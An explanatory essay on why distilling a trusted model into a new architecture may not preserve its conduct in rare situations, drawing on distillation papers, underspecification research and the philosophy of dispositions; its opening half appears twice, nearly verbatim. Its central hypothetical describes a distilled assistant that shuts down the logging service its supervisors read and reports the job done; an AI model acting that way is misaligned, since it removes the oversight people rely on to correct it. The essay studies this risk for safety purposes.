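# Why matching a teacher's outputs on a finite prompt set leaves a student's behaviour in rare situations open

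## Distillation and the argument in outline

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to save money, because a small student that imitates a large teacher keeps much of the teacher's skill and costs less to run. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Buciluă and colleagues, who fitted one small model to the pooled predictions of a large group of models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form.

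A more recent hope is that distillation can transfer values. Suppose a developer has a model whose conduct people have good reason to trust, and wants to replace it with a more capable model of a different design. The developer might train the new model to answer as the old one does, hoping to preserve the good conduct. There is a fairly simple argument that this may fail in exactly the situations where conduct matters most. The argument depends on what the student learns from, so the mechanics of training come first.

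### How the training works

A language model reads a prompt and writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and uses these probabilities to pick the next one. To distil such a model, developers first collect prompts, perhaps from user requests or sets of maths problems. The probability distribution they draw from is called the distillation distribution, and the prompt set is a finite sample from it. They then adjust the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss, which is a single number that measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's.

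The standard loss is the forward KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For one token, with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Take a vocabulary of three words and the prompt "Will it rain tomorrow?"

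| Word | Teacher, p | Student, q | p · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| no | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| perhaps | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |

The last column adds up to a loss of about 0.085. Training lowers it by changing the raw scores from which the student computes its probabilities. In the simplest version of Hinton and colleagues' derivation, the slope of the loss with respect to each word's score is q − p. The slope is −0.2 for "yes", so training raises its score, and +0.1 for each of the other two words, so training lowers theirs. Once q equals p, the slope is zero and the student learns nothing more from that token.

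For whole answers, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, average the divergence over the tokens of each answer and then over the data. With N prompts, and Tᵢ tokens in the answer to prompt i, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ KL( pᵢₜ ‖ qᵢₜ ).

Each pair pᵢₜ and qᵢₜ holds the two models' probabilities for token t, given the prompt and the part of the answer already written.

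Developers run distillation in three ways. In training on text, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to make those tokens more likely. In training on probabilities, the student learns to match the teacher's whole next-token distribution at each position of a fixed text, as in the formula. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token.

Training a student on the teacher's sampled text leads to the same target as training it on the teacher's probabilities, because the samples are an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out. But probabilities carry more information per example. Hinton and colleagues describe an image of a handwritten "2" to which the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another "2", those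 chances may be reversed, and the label "2" alone would not show the difference.

A student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice recovering from its own early mistakes, which then compound. On-policy distillation fixes this by scoring the student's own attempts, usually with the reverse KL, which swaps p and q (about 0.092 in the rain example). *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) does this even between model families that split text into tokens differently. This method corrects the student on a wider range of partial answers, but the prompts still come from the same set.

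### Why distil a trusted model into a new design

A network's weights depend on its architecture, so a developer can copy them into a successor with the same architecture but not into one with different kinds of layers. Outputs are easier to transfer, because almost any model can learn from a list of prompts and answers. Hinton and colleagues drew this conclusion at the outset and proposed to think of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which one can keep while changing the form of the model.

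The usual motive for distillation is cost. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) gives the expense of pretraining new architectures from scratch as the reason for converting existing models. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) distilled a Transformer, the design behind most language models, into a version of Mamba, which replaces the Transformer's attention mechanism with a recurrent one that needs less compute. Their student reached a perplexity of 14.01, close to the teacher's 13.86 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Yet some gaps remained on tasks that rely on recalling earlier parts of the input, so the difference was small on average but not everywhere. The claim that "weights cannot be copied" is also a little too blunt, because they replaced only the attention part of each layer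 and kept the rest from the teacher.

Distillation has already been used, on a modest scale, to preserve a model's behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab took Qwen3-8B, an open model, and trained it further on a mix of company documents and chat. Its score on a test of instruction-following fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then distilled the earlier version of the model into the new one on a broad set of chat prompts, and the score rose to 83% with no loss of the new knowledge. But those prompts were full of instructions to follow, so the behaviour being restored came up all the time.

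*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers a future in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their more capable successors. The paper's hope is that corrigibility, roughly an AI's readiness to accept human correction, would pass from each generation to the next. Distillation is an obvious candidate for that step, but it would have to preserve conduct that everyday prompts hardly ever call for.

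### The activity log

Suppose the teacher is an assistant that runs commands on a company's computers, and human supervisors read a log of every command. The teacher has a disposition, which is a standing tendency to act in some way when certain conditions hold, whether or not those conditions ever arise. In this case, the teacher stops and asks a human before carrying out any instruction that would switch off its log. The instruction need not mention the log. It might be a request to free up memory by stopping every service that customers do not use, including the logging service.

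The developers now distil this teacher into a successor with a new architecture. They draw a million prompts from ordinary work, such as summarising contracts, fixing spreadsheets and debugging programs. None of the prompts involves the log. A million is a realistic figure, since Thinking Machines Lab trained on 400,000 prompts in its maths experiments and estimated that it would need about two million for the next ten points on its test.

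Distillation could produce either of two students that give exactly the teacher's probabilities at every token of every training answer, so both have a loss of zero. When asked to free up memory, the first stops and checks with a human, while the second shuts down the logging service along with the rest and reports that the job is done. The developers want the first, but they can't tell from the training loss which one they have.

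If anything, the example makes distillation look more successful than it is. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs agree with the teacher's. They found that image classifiers often had surprisingly low fidelity, even when student and teacher had the same architecture. They considered two explanations. The distillation data might not distinguish high-fidelity students from low-fidelity ones, a problem they call identifiability, or optimisation might fail, so that the student does not match the teacher even on the training data. They identified optimisation as a key cause. The argument about the log concerns what is left open even if optimisation succeeds perfectly.

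### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Training constrains the student only through its outputs on the sampled prompts.
2. Many possible students match the teacher on those prompts and differ from it on other inputs.
3. The situations in which the teacher's values matter most are rare among the prompts or missing from them.
4. Nothing else in the process selects a student that agrees with the teacher in those situations.

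Hence distillation leaves open whether the student inherits the teacher's conduct there.

The conclusion is only that a low loss on the million prompts is not by itself a reason to be confident that the student will leave the log on. Showing that the student will switch it off, or even that it probably will, would take a further argument about which students training tends to produce.

Premise 1 is close to a description of the procedure. If the only signal is the gap between p and q on the training prompts, a student with no gap there receives no further correction. Some methods are exceptions because they give the student more than the teacher's answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge*, train the student to match some of the teacher's internal representations as well as its final predictions. Moudgil and colleagues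 start the student with most of the teacher's layers already in place. It is unclear how much either practice would help with the log, since even internal representations are matched only on the sampled prompts. In its pure form, the argument applies to a student that receives nothing from the teacher but its outputs.

Premise 2 is a mathematical claim. It is safe for any model flexible enough to treat different prompts differently, because a finite set of answers doesn't determine a function on all inputs. Premise 3 is a claim about the prompts developers use. It holds in the example by stipulation. In practice, a developer who has thought of the log can write prompts about it, and the premise then applies to the situations nobody has thought of.

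That leaves premise 4, which to my mind would be too quick to grant if it came without evidence.

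## Distillation and the argument in outline

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to save money, because a small student keeps much of a large teacher's skill and costs less to run. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Buciluă and colleagues, who fitted one small model to the predictions of a large group of models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form.

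More recently, people have hoped that distillation can transfer values. Suppose a developer wants to replace a model whose conduct people have good reason to trust with a more capable model of a different design. Training the new model to answer as the old one does might preserve the good conduct. A fairly simple argument suggests that this may fail in exactly the situations where conduct matters most. The argument depends on what the student learns from, so the mechanics of distillation come first.

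### How the training works

A language model answers a prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next one. To distil such a model, developers first collect a set of prompts, perhaps from user requests or sets of maths problems. This prompt set is a finite sample from a probability distribution called the distillation distribution. The developers then adjust the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a loss, which is a single number measuring how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's.

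The standard loss is the forward KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For one token, with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Take a vocabulary of three words and the prompt "Will it rain tomorrow?"

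| Word | Teacher, p | Student, q | p · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
| no | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| perhaps | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |

The last column adds up to a loss of about 0.085. Training lowers the loss by changing the raw scores from which the student computes its probabilities. In the simplest case of a derivation by Hinton and colleagues, the slope of the loss with respect to each word's score is q − p. This is −0.2 for "yes" and +0.1 for each of the other two words, so training raises the score for "yes" and lowers the others. Once q equals p, the slope is zero and training on that token no longer changes the scores.

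For whole answers, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, average the divergence over the tokens of each answer and then over the data. With N prompts, and Tᵢ tokens in the answer to prompt i, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ KL( pᵢₜ ‖ qᵢₜ ).

Each pair pᵢₜ and qᵢₜ holds the two models' probabilities for token t, given the prompt and the part of the answer already written.

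Developers use three forms of distillation. In training on text, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to make those tokens more likely. In training on probabilities, the student learns to match the teacher's whole next-token distribution at each position of a fixed text, as in the formula. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token.

Training on the teacher's sampled text leads to the same target as training on its probabilities, because the samples give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out. But probabilities carry more information per example. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a teacher classifying handwritten digits gives one image of a "2" a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another "2", the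 7 may be more likely than the 3. The label "2" alone would leave out this difference between the images.

The on-policy version scores the student's own attempts. This helps with a different weakness, which is that a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from its own early mistakes, and the mistakes compound. Developers often use the reverse KL for this scoring, which swaps p and q (and is about 0.092 in the rain example). *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) uses it even between model families that split text into tokens differently. On-policy training corrects the student on a wider range of half-written answers, but the prompts still come from the same set.

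### Why distil a trusted model into a new design

A network's weights only make sense within its own architecture, so a developer can copy them into a successor that shares that architecture but not into one with different kinds of layers. Outputs are easier to transfer, because almost any model can learn from a list of prompts and answers. Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a developer can keep while changing the form of the model.

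The usual motive for distillation is cost. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) proposes converting existing models because pretraining new architectures from scratch is expensive. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) distilled a Transformer, the design behind most language models, into a version of Mamba, which replaces the Transformer's attention mechanism with a recurrent one that needs less computation. Their student reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) of 14.01 against the teacher's 13.86. Some gaps remained on tasks that rely on recalling earlier parts of the input, so the small average difference did not hold everywhere. They replaced only the attention part of each layer and kept the rest from the teacher, so "weights cannot be copied" is a little too blunt.

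Using distillation to preserve behaviour has a modest precedent. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, further on a mix of company documents and chat, and its score on a test of instruction-following fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then distilled from the earlier version of the model on a broad set of chat prompts, and the score rose to 83% with no loss of the new knowledge. Distillation can therefore transfer behaviour from an earlier version of a model to a later one. But in this case, the behaviour was instruction-following, which came up constantly in the prompts used for distillation.

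*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers a future in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their more capable successors. It expresses the hope that each generation would pass on corrigibility, roughly an AI's readiness to accept human correction, to the next. Distillation is an obvious candidate for that step, but this would be harder because it would have to carry over behaviour that everyday prompts hardly ever call for.

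### The activity log

Suppose the teacher is an assistant that runs commands on a company's computers, and human supervisors read a log of every command. The teacher has a disposition to stop and ask a human before carrying out any instruction that would switch off the log. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. An instruction can switch off the log without mentioning it. For example, the teacher might be asked to free up memory by stopping every service that customers do not use, when the logging service is one of them.

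The developers now distil this teacher into a successor with a new architecture. They use a million prompts from ordinary work, such as summarising contracts, fixing spreadsheets and debugging programs. None of the prompts concerns the log. A million prompts is a realistic number. Thinking Machines Lab trained on 400,000 in its maths experiments, and estimated that raising the model's score on its test from 60% to 70% by the same method would take about two million.

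This training could produce either of two quite different students. Both give exactly the teacher's probabilities at every token of every training answer, so both have a loss of zero. When asked to free up memory, one stops and checks with a human, while the other shuts down the logging service along with the rest and reports that the job is done. The developers want the one that checks, but they can't tell from the training loss whether they have it.

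If anything, the example understates the difficulty of distillation. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs agree with the teacher's, and found that fidelity was often surprisingly low even when the two had the same architecture. One possible cause, which they call identifiability, is that the distillation data cannot distinguish high-fidelity students from low-fidelity ones. Another, which they concluded was a key part of the problem, is that optimisation fails, so the student does not match the teacher even on the training data. The argument about the log assumes that optimisation succeeds perfectly, so only the identifiability problem remains.

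### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Training constrains the student only through its outputs on the sampled prompts.
2. Many possible students match the teacher on those prompts and differ from it on other inputs.
3. The situations in which the teacher's values matter most are rare among the prompts or missing from them.
4. Nothing else in the process selects a student that agrees with the teacher in those situations.

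Hence distillation leaves open whether the student inherits the teacher's conduct there.

The conclusion is only that a low loss on the million prompts is not, by itself, a reason to be confident that the student will leave the log on. It does not follow that the student will switch off the log, or even that it probably will. Either claim would need a further argument about which students training tends to produce.

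Premise 1 does little more than describe the procedure. If the only signal is the gap between p and q on the training prompts, a student with no gap there receives no further correction. In its pure form, the argument concerns a student that learns only from the teacher's outputs, but some methods give the student more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge*, train the student to match some of the teacher's internal representations as well as its final predictions, and Moudgil and colleagues start with most of the teacher's layers already in place. How much either method would help with the log is unclear, since internals that match on the sampled prompts may still differ on others.

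Premise 2 is a mathematical claim that is safe to accept for any sufficiently flexible model, because finitely many answers never determine a function on all inputs. Premise 3 is about the prompts that developers actually use. The example assumes that it holds. In practice, a developer who has thought of the log can write prompts about it, and the premise then applies to the situations that nobody has thought of.

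Premise 4 is the one most open to doubt. Training does not draw at random from all the students that fit.

### Where the replies strike

A training process's inductive bias is whatever leads it to select one model over another when both fit the data. If student and teacher share their inductive biases, the trained student may well match the teacher on the log, even though no prompt required it to. This objection to premise 4 has some evidence behind it.

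The oldest piece is an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, who removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they raised a single parameter that had made the student too reluctant to answer "3", it misread only 14. That is impressive for a digit it had never seen, but the task was easier than the case of the log for two reasons. They chose the size of the correction using test results, which included threes. The teacher's outputs on the other digits also included a probability for "3", so the training data carried information about threes. It is much less obvious that a teacher's answers about contracts and spreadsheets contain information about what it would do about its log.

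They do sometimes seem to contain such traces. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of one teacher, Qwen3-32B, to opposite tendencies: one to avoid harm to people even when its task suffered, the other to accept the harm. Both versions answered the same ordinary science and reasoning questions, and the researchers used only the correct answers to train students with other base models (a base model is the pretrained model from which further training starts). In test scenarios that set a business goal against a risk of human harm, a Granite student avoided the harm 52% of the time if it had learned from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28% if it had learned from the other. So Premise 4 cannot be quite right as a universal claim. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with Mistral teachers, the same Granite model showed little difference. A shift in how often a student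 avoids harm is also considerably less than agreement in one particular kind of case, which is what the log requires.

Starting from the same model as the teacher seems to help a student a great deal. Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to improve a base model at maths, then distilled the result back into the same base model using one prompt and 5,120 scored attempts at it. The student roughly matched the teacher on a test of other problems. A successor with a new architecture doesn't share its teacher's starting point. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* lists compatible "thinking patterns" between student and teacher among the conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed.

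Some safety researchers would like premise 4 to be true. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a capable model that may have bad propensities, and proposes distilling it on carefully chosen data in the hope that the skills transfer and the propensities do not. It also raises the concern that training might recover the original model's internal structure. That would work against this plan, though it would help anyone trying to preserve a trusted model's values.

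The other two replies dispute premise 3, that the important situations are rare or missing among the prompts, rather than premise 4. One is to broaden the distillation distribution until it gives weight to the inputs that will occur in use. If one prompt in ten thousand put the log at stake, a million prompts would include about a hundred such cases. The other is disagreement search, in which developers generate prompts on which teacher and student differ most, then train the student on them. Nobody needs to think of the log in advance, provided the search finds it. Premise 2 still holds under both replies, because the set stays finite however many prompts the developers add, and many students still fit it. Both replies therefore depend on whether the situations left out matter.

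## Dispositions and why finitely many answers do not fix them

In the log example, the developers want to know what the student would do in a situation that never came up in training. Philosophers' standard first attempt at analysing claims about dispositions is the simple conditional analysis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) states it, an object is disposed to respond in a certain way under a certain condition if and only if it would respond that way if the condition held. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The teacher is disposed to protect its log if it would stop and ask a human when given an instruction that would switch the log off.

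The same article notes that two objects can differ in their dispositions merely because of what they would do. Distillation compares only what the models actually output, so it can transmit a disposition only through outputs that show it or through any traces it leaves in other answers.

### Behaviour, stated values and internal states

If we asked the student what it would do about the log, its reply would be a statement about its values, and such statements are a poor guide to conduct. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A language model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions when it faces a concrete scenario. The two often diverge in people, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that they diverge in language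 models too.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. The predictions barely correlated with the measured behaviour (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but the same models did about as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general". Models' self-reports seem to reflect mostly a general theory of AI assistants, with a bias towards flattering answers.

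Stated reasons still carry some information about how a model chooses. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs graded low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes. A simple regression fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80.4% of its choices on new pairs. In 61% of cases, the attribute the model named as most important was also the most important one in the regression.

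Distillation has a further problem that would remain even if the teacher's self-reports were accurate. A student can reproduce the teacher's answer to "Would you ever switch off your log?" word for word and still shut down the logging service when a different prompt asks it to free up memory. Adding questions about values to the prompt set makes the student match the teacher's statements, but not necessarily its conduct.

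A disposition also differs from the internal state that produces it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) uses "causal basis" for a property of a fragile glass that, together with being struck, causes it to break. He points out that different fragile things may have different causal bases. A student with a different architecture could therefore have the teacher's disposition even if its internals look nothing like the teacher's. Conversely, a model can hold information internally that never affects its answers.

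*Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) tries to tell these cases apart for knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It compares a model's answers, after a gate has suppressed them, with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If only the answers get worse, the gate is hiding the knowledge, but if the probe gets worse too, the knowledge is gone, as far as that probe can detect. On held-out questions, the gap between the two was 13% (biology), 7% (chemistry) and −5% (cybersecurity) of what a pure output filter would produce, so the gates mostly removed the knowledge. But the chemistry figure was 53% on the questions used to select the gates, and the chemistry probe did worse than the model's own answers even without a gate, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

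### Masks, mimics and finks

The simple conditional analysis has well-known counterexamples, and some have practical counterparts in language models. In the simplest, known as a mask, careful packing would keep a fragile glass from breaking if struck, yet most people would still call the glass fragile. Similarly, suppose software deletes the teacher's questions and tells the teacher to go ahead. The teacher is still disposed to ask, but its questions never reach the pipeline's output. If developers collect training answers from that output, a student that copied them perfectly would lack the disposition.

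The opposite case is a mimic. In one of Lewis's examples, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart, so the dish would break if struck even though it isn't fragile. A student whose commands run through a permission system might look careful in the same way. It tries to stop the logging service, the system halts the command and sends a human a query, and a tester who sees only the query credits the student with caution.

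A fink adds or removes a disposition at the moment of the test. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and would make it unbreakable the instant anything struck it, so the glass would not break even though it is fragile. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is probably a service that passes any request mentioning security to a more careful model. A test with such a request would never reach the model that handles everything else.

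Lewis repairs the simple analysis by saying that a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would, if kept for long enough, combine with the condition to cause the response. This deals with the sorcerer, because the glass would break if it kept its structure. As Schlosser notes in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, it does not deal with packing, because a packed glass keeps its structure and still does not break. Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis by building the absence of interference into the condition, so that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that their defence fails.

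This remains unsettled as a general theory. The dispute matters less for a language model, because the developers can specify the test conditions. They can fix the weights and standing instructions, remove any filter or router, and read the raw output. The simple conditional is good enough under those conditions, and "the teacher's disposition" below means what the teacher would do under them.

Lewis holds that exact intrinsic duplicates, subject to the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He therefore counts the sorcerer's glass as fragile, since it matches every other glass off the production line. A copy of the teacher's weights running on the same software is about as close to an intrinsic duplicate as engineering allows, so it inherits all of the teacher's dispositions, including those nobody has thought of. The principle does not apply to a distilled student, which is a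 different object that has given the same responses so far. Developers who move to a new architecture therefore lose this reason to expect all of the teacher's dispositions to carry over.

Dispositions also come in degrees, especially in models that pick their words at random from a distribution. Manley and Wasserman, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, propose that an object is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where the condition holds. For the log, let C be the set of requests that would switch it off, and let M(x) be the probability that model M stops and asks when given request x. The strength of the disposition is then a weighted average,

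D(M) = Σ w(x) · M(x), summed over the requests x in C,

where the weights w(x) add up to one. The main trouble with the account is that nobody knows how to set the weights, and that trouble carries over. Suppose that nine in ten such requests are innocent attempts to free up memory and one in ten is an attempt to hide something. A student that always asks in the innocent cases and never in the others scores 0.9 if the weights follow frequency. It scores 0.5 if the two kinds of request count equally, and less still if the weights follow the damage done.

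### A student with a patch

Premise 2 of the argument was that many students match the teacher on the training prompts and differ from it elsewhere. One can prove this by building such a student. Write T(x) for the teacher's behaviour on prompt x, and S for the million training prompts. Let R be the set of prompts that ask for something that would switch off the log. By assumption, S contains no prompt from R. Finally, let A be an assistant that carries out every instruction without asking. The patched student Q behaves as follows:

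Q(x) = A(x) if x is in R, and Q(x) = T(x) otherwise.

Q gives exactly the teacher's probabilities on every training prompt, so its loss is zero. On-policy distillation does not change this, because its prompts also lie outside R. But when asked to free up memory, Q stops the logging service without checking.

A network could implement this with three parts. One part reproduces the teacher, another reproduces the compliant assistant, and a small detector outputs g = 1 for prompts in R and g = 0 for all others. The network's raw score for each word is (1 − g) times the first part's score plus g times the second's. The detector could simply check whether the words "stop" and "services" appear close together, provided no training prompt triggers it. The construction assumes that the new architecture can reproduce the teacher's answers and has some spare capacity. The developers already rely on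 the first assumption, because distillation could not succeed without it.

The construction can use more than one patch. For each of twenty prompts outside the training set, a student can either do what the teacher does or do the opposite, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 students with zero loss. Only one of them agrees with the teacher on all twenty. These students need not be equally likely, so the count does not mean that the developers have a one-in-a-million chance of getting the one that agrees.

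A held-out test on fresh prompts from the same distribution does not help if that distribution never produces a prompt from R. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as a guarantee about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure could return many models that do equally well on that test. It compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which many solutions can satisfy.

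They also distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. Their example of this failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. In the log example, by contrast, the student that asks and the student that doesn't get the same score, so no amount of further training on those prompts would favour either.

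Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, try to measure the size of the problem. Their "degree of underspecification" is the share of all models in a class that belong to the largest group satisfying two conditions. The first is that every member has low error on training and validation data, and the second is that any two members give different predictions on almost all inputs from outside the training distribution. For yes-or-no predictions, the second condition is too strong as written, because among any three models at least two must give the same answer to each question. The log example requires only that two good students differ on the inputs that matter. Teney et al. are still right that, without further assumptions, developers cannot use performance on the training distribution to choose a model for inputs outside it.

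### When finitely many points are enough

So far nothing has restricted which students are possible apart from the need for some spare room. Polynomials show how much that matters. Let the teacher be the function f(x) = x² + 1, and let the training inputs be 0, 1 and 2, where it gives 1, 2 and 5. Consider the students

g(x) = x² + 1 + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2).

The last term is zero at all three training inputs, so the student matches the teacher there for every value of c. At x = 10 the teacher gives 101, while the student gives 101 + 720c, which is 29 when c = −0.1. The right choice of c can produce any output at x = 10. The same construction works for any finite number of training inputs, with one factor in the product for each input.

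Now suppose the developers know that the student is a polynomial of degree two at most. This rules out the term with c, which has degree three. The difference between two polynomials of degree two at most also has degree two at most, so it can equal zero at no more than two points unless it is zero everywhere. The difference between the student and the teacher is zero at three points, so the two must agree at 10, at 1,000 and at every other input. In general, d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d or less.

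Finitely many answers can therefore fully determine a student's behaviour if the class of possible students is narrow enough. The regression that Freedman and Toni used is one such narrow class. It has five adjustable numbers, one for each attribute and one constant, so a few hundred choices are ample for fitting it. It predicted new choices well partly because the new problems had the same four attributes and three grades as the old ones.

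It is not clear where language models fall between these extremes. A student has billions of weights, but a million answers of several hundred tokens each, with a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every token, can easily supply more numbers than that. Counting equations and unknowns therefore does not prove that two students of the same fixed size can match the teacher exactly on these answers and still differ elsewhere. Methods for recovering a network through chosen queries rely on restrictions such as a fixed size.

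Exact matching is too much to hope for in practice, however, and small errors can grow quickly away from the data. Return to polynomials of degree two, and suppose the student may be off by 0.01 at each training input. Its value at 10 is

g(10) = 36 · g(0) − 80 · g(1) + 45 · g(2),

so the errors can add up to (36 + 80 + 45) × 0.01 = 1.61. The student's error at 10 can be 161 times as large as its worst training error, even though its class is so narrow that a perfect fit would have settled everything. Stanton and colleagues found that real students often fail to match the teacher even on the training data, so this weaker case is the realistic one.

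### Grue and quus

Philosophers discussed versions of this problem long before anyone distilled a network. Nelson Goodman's version concerns generalisation from observed instances. Seeing many green emeralds seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented a rival predicate, "grue". The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* define an object as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and no one has. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue. If instances support generalisations, the same emeralds also support the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that the unexamined ones are blue.

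The patched student is a grue-like continuation of the teacher's answers. Goodman's puzzle makes it harder to dismiss such a continuation on the ground that grue is an artificial predicate with a switch in it and green is simple, because which predicate has the switch depends on which predicates a speaker starts with. Call an object bleen if it is blue and somebody has observed it before now, or green and nobody has. A speaker who started with grue and bleen would define green as grue if observed before now and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker green would be the predicate with the switch.

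The same reversal works for the log, since we can describe Q as the teacher with an exception for requests that would stop the log, or the teacher as Q with an exception for those requests. Which of them counts as simple depends on the terms used to describe them. For a trained network, the relevant terms are presumably whatever its architecture and optimiser make easy to represent and find, and these may not match what a human would call simple.

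The parallel with Goodman's problem does not extend to justification. Goodman wanted to know why it is reasonable to expect emeralds to be green rather than grue. The developers need to know only what a particular training procedure will produce, and they can find out by running it and examining the result, whether or not any principle of reasoning justifies that result.

Saul Kripke's version, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, is about rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes it as a sceptical argument against a certain conception of meaning. Verheggen's *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* presents the problem through someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The answer is surely 125, but a sceptic suggests that by "+" this person always meant a different function, quus. Sider's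 *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reproduces the definition, in which x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5.

This example closely resembles the log if we treat it as a case of distillation. Suppose the teacher adds and the prompts are all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56. There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 such prompts, and a student that computes quus gets every one right. The point about restricted classes holds here too. If the student must have the form ax + by + c, the answers to 0 + 0, 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 determine a, b and c, and quus is ruled out because it doesn't have that form.

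Kripke's sceptic goes further and asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition. One proposal is that they were disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke replies that a person's dispositions are finite as well, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and that people are disposed to make mistakes. If meaning addition were just being disposed to give certain answers, a person who reliably made mistakes in long sums would mean something else by "+".

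These replies raise a problem for value transfer that better matching would not solve. Even a student that agreed with the teacher on every prompt would have copied its dispositions, including its errors. If the teacher fails to notice when a fifty-page request affects the log, a perfect student will fail to notice too. Whether the student has inherited the teacher's values or only its habits depends on whether values are more than dispositions, and Kripke's argument gives some reason to think they are. The developers might well prefer a student that follows the rule the teacher was following imperfectly, but distillation gives them no way to specify that.

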